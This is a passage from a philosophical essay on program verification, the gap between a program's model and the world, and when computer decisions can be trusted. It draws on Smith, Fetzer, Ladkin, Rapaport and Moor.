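Rapaport's regress, in which every formal description of the hardware must be checked against another, begins only if every step must be proved. An engineer who doubts the description of a chip can apply a voltage to the chip and measure the output. The measurement may be wrong, and the chip may behave differently next week, but the engineer doesn't need another formal description to make the check. So the argument shows that proof cannot replace observation, which is true of every claim about physical things and which Fetzer had already said about programs. It doesn't show that formal descriptions of hardware are unreliable, or that it was pointless for the verifiers of seL4 to extend their proof down to the binary code.

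Rapaport compares the problem to the Computability Thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone can compute by following an algorithm. Nobody can prove the thesis formally either, because it relates a formal idea to an informal one. The comparison somewhat weakens his case, since most computer scientists accept the thesis on the evidence despite the lack of a proof.

### Smith and Fetzer compared

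According to Rapaport, Fetzer thinks computing is about the world, so a correct program can fail because a part breaks or because conditions are wrong, as they would be for a cook using an earthly hollandaise recipe on the moon. In Smith's view, a correct program can fail because computing works on a model, and the model may not match the world.

The difference matters to whoever has to repair the system. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts how, in June 1980, an American warning computer replaced some of the zeros in its routine messages about missile launches with 2s, so that first 2 and then 200 missiles seemed to be on their way. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. A new chip would fix the first fault. Replacing every part of the radar at Thule would not have helped,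 because the new parts would also have detected the moon.

But Rapaport's contrast makes Smith sound less concerned with hardware than he was. Smith insists that computers are not pure abstractions, because "we plug them in", and he mentions a faulty chip in a warning system as one example of how things go wrong. He had accepted Fetzer's main point three years before Fetzer published it, but he thought hardware was by far the easiest part to get right.

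Rapaport also says that Smith and Fetzer both think the project of program verification fails. This overstates their views. Smith welcomes anything that removes errors and calls a proof "added insurance" on top of experience in real use, and Fetzer wanted proof to be one method among several. Rapaport's statement is accurate only if the project was meant to guarantee that a system will do what people want, and most of its supporters denied ever having that aim.

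### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin replied to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), before he tried to refute Fetzer with a specification that nothing can violate. Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point of a computer system, but he denies that every system depends on the kind of model Smith describes.

Ladkin's example of such a model is a small aeroplane in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object with its own size and weight. He contrasts it with saying that there are five oranges in a bowl. Someone who says this is reporting a feature of the bowl, at least according to realists about mathematics such as the philosopher Penelope Maddy, and has not built a replica of anything. Smith had written that all abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin answers that it can be perfectly true that his jacket is red, even if he doesn't mention the pockets.

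This is right, since the statement that missiles reflect radar is true even though it omits the moon. But the warning system can still fail if its designer also assumes that only missiles will produce such alarming echoes. Whether an omission is harmless depends on what is in the world and how the machine will respond to it, and no one can deduce that from the description alone.

Ladkin's other main argument comes from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If people perceived only ideas of things, as Locke supposedly held, they could never find out whether the ideas resembled the things. Likewise, if designers knew the world only through models, they could not tell a good model from a bad one. Since they evidently can, Ladkin concludes that they must have some direct access to the world, and so can sometimes describe it in a specification without using a model. Smith, however, never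 says that people know the world only through models. He says that they often learn how good a model is by acting on it, as the Air Force did in the case of the moon.

Ladkin is more convincing about which systems can be verified. If a program only has to find the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, people can state exactly what they want and prove that the program delivers it. To allow for breakdowns, Ladkin changes the requirement from P to "either the hardware has failed or P". If P is false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Ladkin says that no similar clause protects against faulty requirements. A clause such as "or we forgot something" would excuse any result and would not show who should fix the problem.

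Smith's factoring example is also a purely mathematical task, yet his programmer got the specification wrong twice. A mathematical task removes the gap between model and world, but people can still fail to say what they mean. Ladkin's conclusion that some programs provably do what people intend is true of tasks simple enough for everyone to agree on the specification.

### Do accidents come from requirements?

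Accident records should show whether Smith is right about where systems fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had worked on safety-critical software for nearly forty years, wrote in a February 2020 column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Daylight reads the column as a renewal of Smith's concerns. Leveson had examined hundreds of such accidents and found none caused by a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. One of her examples is guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Like Smith, she holds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Jackson, Millett and colleagues objected to her account of a National Academies report they had edited, and she withdrew that account, but they said that the report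 supported her main arguments.

Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, distrust claims that an accident was caused by deficient requirements. Any accident can be blamed on the requirements by reasoning that engineers would have prevented the problem if they had known about it. They describe an airliner that lost power in one engine a few minutes after take-off, when both channels of the engine's electronic controller shut down. One channel had corrupted memory, and investigators suspected cracked solder joints in the other. Both channels had the same weakness because their circuit boards used the same type of resistor. Blaming the requirements for not demanding resistance to memory errors would draw attention away from the circuit boards.

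In the surveys they cite, requirements account for between 8% and 40% of problems. The lowest figure comes from more than 16,000 bug reports, and many bugs never hurt anyone, so it is weak evidence about accidents. The highest comes from a British review of failures in industrial control systems, which attributed another 11% to software bugs. Requirements therefore account for nearly four fifths of the failures due to those two causes. That supports Leveson's emphasis on requirements but not her "virtually all", and it leaves a fair number of failures that proofs might have prevented.

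An investigator could blame the failure to account for the moon on the requirement, because it listed meteors but not the moon, or on the designers, because the requirement to reject false alarms was clear enough and they failed to meet it. A verifier would have had to choose between these readings before starting the proof, but would have noticed the choice only if they had already thought of the moon.

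## What Rapaport concludes about trusting software that acts

In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, Rapaport distinguishes the steps a computer carries out (A) from the purpose somebody has for them (G). Following Robin Hill, who writes on the philosophy of computing, he asks whether a program has the form "do A" or "to accomplish G, do A".

### When A succeeds and G fails

Rapaport once watched a demonstration of a program that directed a robot to move blocks. The robot mishandled a block, but the program assumed that every action succeeded and went on to its next instructions. His accounts of the failure differ. In his tenth chapter, the robot fails to pick up a block that is out of place, so the program's record of the block's position is already wrong before the robot moves. In his sixteenth, the record becomes wrong when the robot drops the block.

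His other case comes from the philosopher Carol Cleland. A cook mixes eggs, butter and lemon juice according to a recipe. On Earth this produces hollandaise sauce, but Cleland supposes that on the Moon the ingredients do not emulsify. She concludes that no Turing machine can carry out the procedure of making hollandaise, because its success depends on physical causes. Rapaport replies that A is computable in both places, even if G fails on the Moon. He blames the environment for the spoiled sauce and incomplete information for the lost block, but the recipe also lacks information, since it does not mention the Moon.

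Rapaport leans towards treating an algorithm as "do A", with no goal stated. When he first had to teach spreadsheets, his teaching assistant told him what to enter in three cells, and he did it without knowing that he was adding two numbers. He also borrows Brian Hayes's example of an ant that helps build a graveyard without planning to, by picking up a dead ant when it is carrying none and putting it down near another. Peter Suber disagrees, arguing that nobody can tell a good execution from a crash without knowing what the programmer wanted. Rapaport grants that knowing the goal helps people, but he says the machine needs only the instructions.

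Another of Rapaport's stories supports his opponents' case more than he admits. When his wife opened a restaurant, she wrote him instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking. The instructions had gaps, and he needed to know the purpose of a step to fill them. He decided that she had given him only a sketch of an algorithm, and that a complete one would have made knowing the purpose unnecessary. But somebody has to judge whether the instructions are complete, and can only do that by comparing them with their purpose and with any problems that might arise on the way to the bank.

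"Correct" is ambiguous for the same reason. If a program is just "do A", the robot's program was correct and the recipe works on the Moon, but if it is "to accomplish G, do A", both failed, even if somebody had proved beforehand that A met its specification. Jerry Fodor imagined a program that simulates the Six Day War and another that plays chess, both with the same internal steps, so a single run could play chess well but simulate the war inaccurately.

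Rapaport suggests that a correctness proof may be a proof that A satisfies G, with the specification expressing the goal. What the proof establishes then depends on how someone writes the goal. If the specification requires only that the program's record show the block in its new position, the robot's program may have met it, even though the people watching wanted the block itself to move.

### Bringing the world into the program

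The obvious remedy is feedback. Rapaport says the robot might have done much better with a sensor to detect that it had lost the block and a routine for handling the error. Smith similarly describes an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and uses cameras or force sensors to check how well its model fits. He adds that learning from action also requires a way to revise the model and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures", which a robot has when it drops a block but not after every mistake.

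A sensor also measures only what somebody chose to measure. A force sensor can detect whether a hand is holding something, but it can't tell the right block from another of the same weight. The laser-controlled cruise control in Rapaport's 2008 Toyota Sienna was designed to stop working when the windscreen wipers were on or the car ahead was dirty. The designers had foreseen those conditions, but their solution required a driver who could take over. Rapaport therefore wanted his son to learn to control the car's speed before relying on the system.

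The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro instead accepts the form "to accomplish G, do A", but insists that G include everything relevant. The recipe becomes "to make hollandaise sauce on Earth, do A", which doesn't cover the Moon. Rapaport compares this to a mathematical function that is undefined for inputs outside its domain. He also describes a "Denver cake mix" strategy, named after the alternative directions he has heard manufacturers print for high-altitude Denver. A program could check where it is, do A on Earth, and do something else on the Moon, even if it only prints an error message.

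It is hard to specify "everything relevant". A manufacturer can print directions for Denver because somebody already knows that altitude affects cakes, but nobody at Thule had listed the Moon as something to account for. "On Earth" is also a crude condition, since it rules out baking on the Moon but not baking with rancid butter.

Programmers can put such conditions into a program's preconditions and postconditions, where a verifier can use them in a proof. Leslie Lamport, whom Rapaport quotes, recommends embedding the specification in the code as a comment so that the two don't get separated, as a blueprint and a building can. A computer ignores comments, but it can check the same conditions while the program runs. For example, before the robot puts a block down, the program could check that the hand is holding it. A proof would have to assume this, while the check tests it just before the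 robot acts, which would also help with the kind of worry Fetzer raises about a part that worked this morning and has since broken.

But the check is only as reliable as the information it uses. Suppose the program sets a variable called "holding" to true whenever it closes the hand. The check will pass even if the block is on the floor. A check that used a force sensor would correctly fail. The program would still need something safe to do next, and an aeroplane in flight can't simply stop as a block-stacking robot can.

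Rapaport concludes that bringing the world into a program in these ways is "necessarily partial and incomplete", because the program still deals with a model. This fits his theory of syntactic semantics, which holds that symbols have meaning for a computer only through their relations to other things inside it. For example, Karel, a robot used in teaching, can turn only left, so a programmer defines "turnright" as three left turns. People read the word as a direction, but for Karel it is only a name for those three instructions. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), Rapaport had already asked whether algorithms can be characterized in such internal terms alone or must involve a purpose in the world.

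On this view, Shapiro's tactic enlarges the model but leaves a gap between the model and the world. Feedback does somewhat more. A sensor reading also becomes a symbol inside the machine, as Rapaport says, but the block's position determines which symbol. Readings can therefore show that the model is wrong on any point that somebody has arranged to measure. Without such measurements, there would be no evidence of the reliability Rapaport requires when he further concludes that "empirical reliability must supplement program verification".

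### Moor's test of competence

In his seventeenth chapter, *Should We Trust Computers?*, Rapaport asks how people could judge that reliability. Much of the chapter responds to the philosopher James Moor, who argues in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that computers do make decisions, and that how well they make them is an empirical matter. His example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, evaluated the positions, improved by playing and eventually beat a champion.

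Hill objects that a program only implements decisions people made when they wrote it. Rapaport thinks Hill is largely right about where the program's methods come from. But when the program meets a new situation, it acts without further instructions from the programmer.

Moor would judge a computer as we judge people, by its record of decisions and the justifications it gives. How much each counts depends on how clear the standards are. Someone who regularly picks winning horses need not explain how, because the standard is clear. A professor's grades are harder to classify as right or wrong, so we have to ask for the reasons. Moor's example of a computer working under such fuzzy standards is MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules and could explain which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations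 acceptable.

Moor did not think examining a computer's inner workings was essential, at least in principle. People trust other people's judgement without looking into their brains, and a good enough performance can justify trusting a computer. He still thought inspection was useful in practice, since a program that generally performs well may have hidden bugs.

He then rejects three rules that might seem sensible:

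- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* A computer might diagnose illnesses so much better than people that letting it decide would save many lives.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people can make better.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* If computers drove cars more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people intervened, it might be better to prevent them from intervening.

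Rapaport accepts only one prohibition, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values or the priorities among them. He also says that people have a continuing responsibility to ask what a computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use the computer than a person. He warns against accepting "the computer says so" as an answer. For example, a company might announce that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the computer had only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

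Rapaport makes Moor sound more cautious than he was. He says Moor suggested that people should let competent computers decide and then accept or reject the result, as they would a doctor's advice. Rapaport himself would like people to treat computers this way whenever there is time. But Moor explicitly denied that people must always be able to override the machine, and his example of the cars is a case where they should not be able to.

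Rapaport also questions Moor's prohibition on choosing values, asking "But why not?" He considers the answer that computers can't be legally or morally responsible because they aren't persons. He then asks what would follow if artificial intelligence succeeded, but leaves that question for a later chapter.

Deborah Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that the prohibition is impossible to follow, because values are intertwined in computer decision making. For example, a program like MYCIN has to balance the chance of a cure against the risk of harm when it recommends a drug. If the designers chose that balance, Moor can say that people set the priority and the computer applied it. If the program learned the balance from past cases, it may be applying a priority that nobody consciously chose. It has not strictly broken Moor's rule, because it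 has not decided what people ought to value, but the rule gives less protection than he hoped.

### Systems whose workings nobody can inspect

Rapaport lists four possible sources of an untrustworthy decision: the criteria for making it, the cases from which a learning system learned those criteria, the program itself, and the data about the case at hand. He supposes for the sake of argument that the data are accurate and that someone has formally verified the program. The criteria and the training cases can still be bad. He quotes an article reporting that Nikon's camera software misread pictures of Asian people as blinking. The article blames such errors on the images engineers choose for training. A gap in the training cases can therefore do the same damage as a designer's model that omits the moon, and a proof about the program would not reveal the gap.

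An ordinary board-game program can have explicit rules and a record of the moves it considered, and a programmer could make it explain its choice. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion, relied almost entirely on neural networks, and a person could hardly check its reasoning. A 2016 editorial in *Nature* said that such machines would "demand faith". Rapaport answers that trusting them need not require faith, because success is itself evidence, just as an axiom's usefulness is evidence for it although nobody can prove it. He imagines finding an undocumented computer in the desert that reliably solves some type of problem, and he sees no reason not to trust it.

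Earlier in the chapter, however, he insists that people should be able and willing to question a computer "so as to understand the reasons for the decision". He also proposes calling an algorithm rational if someone can study how it works or the program can explain its decision. The desert computer might fail that test. If so, his suggestion that objecting to computer decisions amounts to objecting to rationality does not apply to it.

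Moor's distinction between standards removes some of this tension. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, so a long record may be enough. But APACHE, a system that Rapaport discusses, can make decisions about when to withhold life support. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the record is much harder to interpret and the justifications matter more. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, consider opacity an especially serious problem in criminal justice, health care, finance and the allocation of scarce resources. In many of these decisions, people also disagree about what would count as a correct answer.

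Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn worry that people who use APACHE may come to feel less responsible for what they decide. Rapaport asks in reply whether a textbook on the same subject would have that effect, and whether doctors would be remiss if they failed to consult an expert computer. These are fair questions, but a doctor can examine a textbook's reasons, so the comparison is weaker for a system that gives none. Rapaport leaves readers to decide whether people must take such a system's decisions "merely on faith" or should keep some decisions away from it.

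Rapaport is more willing to trust software in emergencies. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Germany. An automatic system had instructed the Russian pilot to fly over the other aircraft, while a tired, overworked controller had told him to fly under it. He obeyed the controller, and everyone on both aircraft died. Rapaport contrasts this with the airliner that came down safely on the Hudson River in 2009, and reports William Langewiesche's argument that the safe landing was due mainly to the plane's computerized controls.

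Neither accident is a record in Moor's sense, since both are memorable because of how they ended. One would also need to know how often the computer's advice was bad to judge whether pilots should generally obey it. Rapaport opens the same discussion by quoting Nathan Heller, who thinks passengers are safer in the care of computers but mentions the lethal computer failures of the Boeing 737 MAX 8.

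### Reliable rather than correct

Smith observes that nobody asks for correct people. He says individual actions can be correct or incorrect, but we hope for reliability, experience and a sense of responsibility in a person. An army tells soldiers to obey their commander, but it may court-martial a soldier who murders women and children on strict orders. Instructions are always incomplete, and people rely on the soldier's judgement when the instructions do not fit the situation.

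Smith did not think that engineers could build responsibility into the machine instead. People are sometimes responsible without knowing what makes them so, and so they can't specify it. He also judged the artificial intelligence of 1985 to be as far from human responsibility as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon. That comparison has dated, but it doesn't affect his other argument, that even a responsible machine would sometimes do the wrong thing because, like responsible people, it would reason from a partial model.

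Smith's standard of reliability is close to Moor's, since people usually accept a program after it has worked for some time in the setting where they plan to use it. But Smith adds that during this trial period "there always has to be room for failure". A checkers program can lose a thousand games while it improves. The planned American missile defence could never have had such a trial period. The standard for success would have been clear, since the missiles either get through or they don't, but there would have been no record to judge it by.

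At the end of Chapter 16, Rapaport repeats Smith's remark that a person who has to decide in a hurry should make us as uneasy as a computer, because both would be acting on incomplete information. In the next chapter he returns to emergencies and asks whether people must sometimes let the computer decide. Smith had suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down, so that people would have time to find out whether the radar had detected missiles or the moon.
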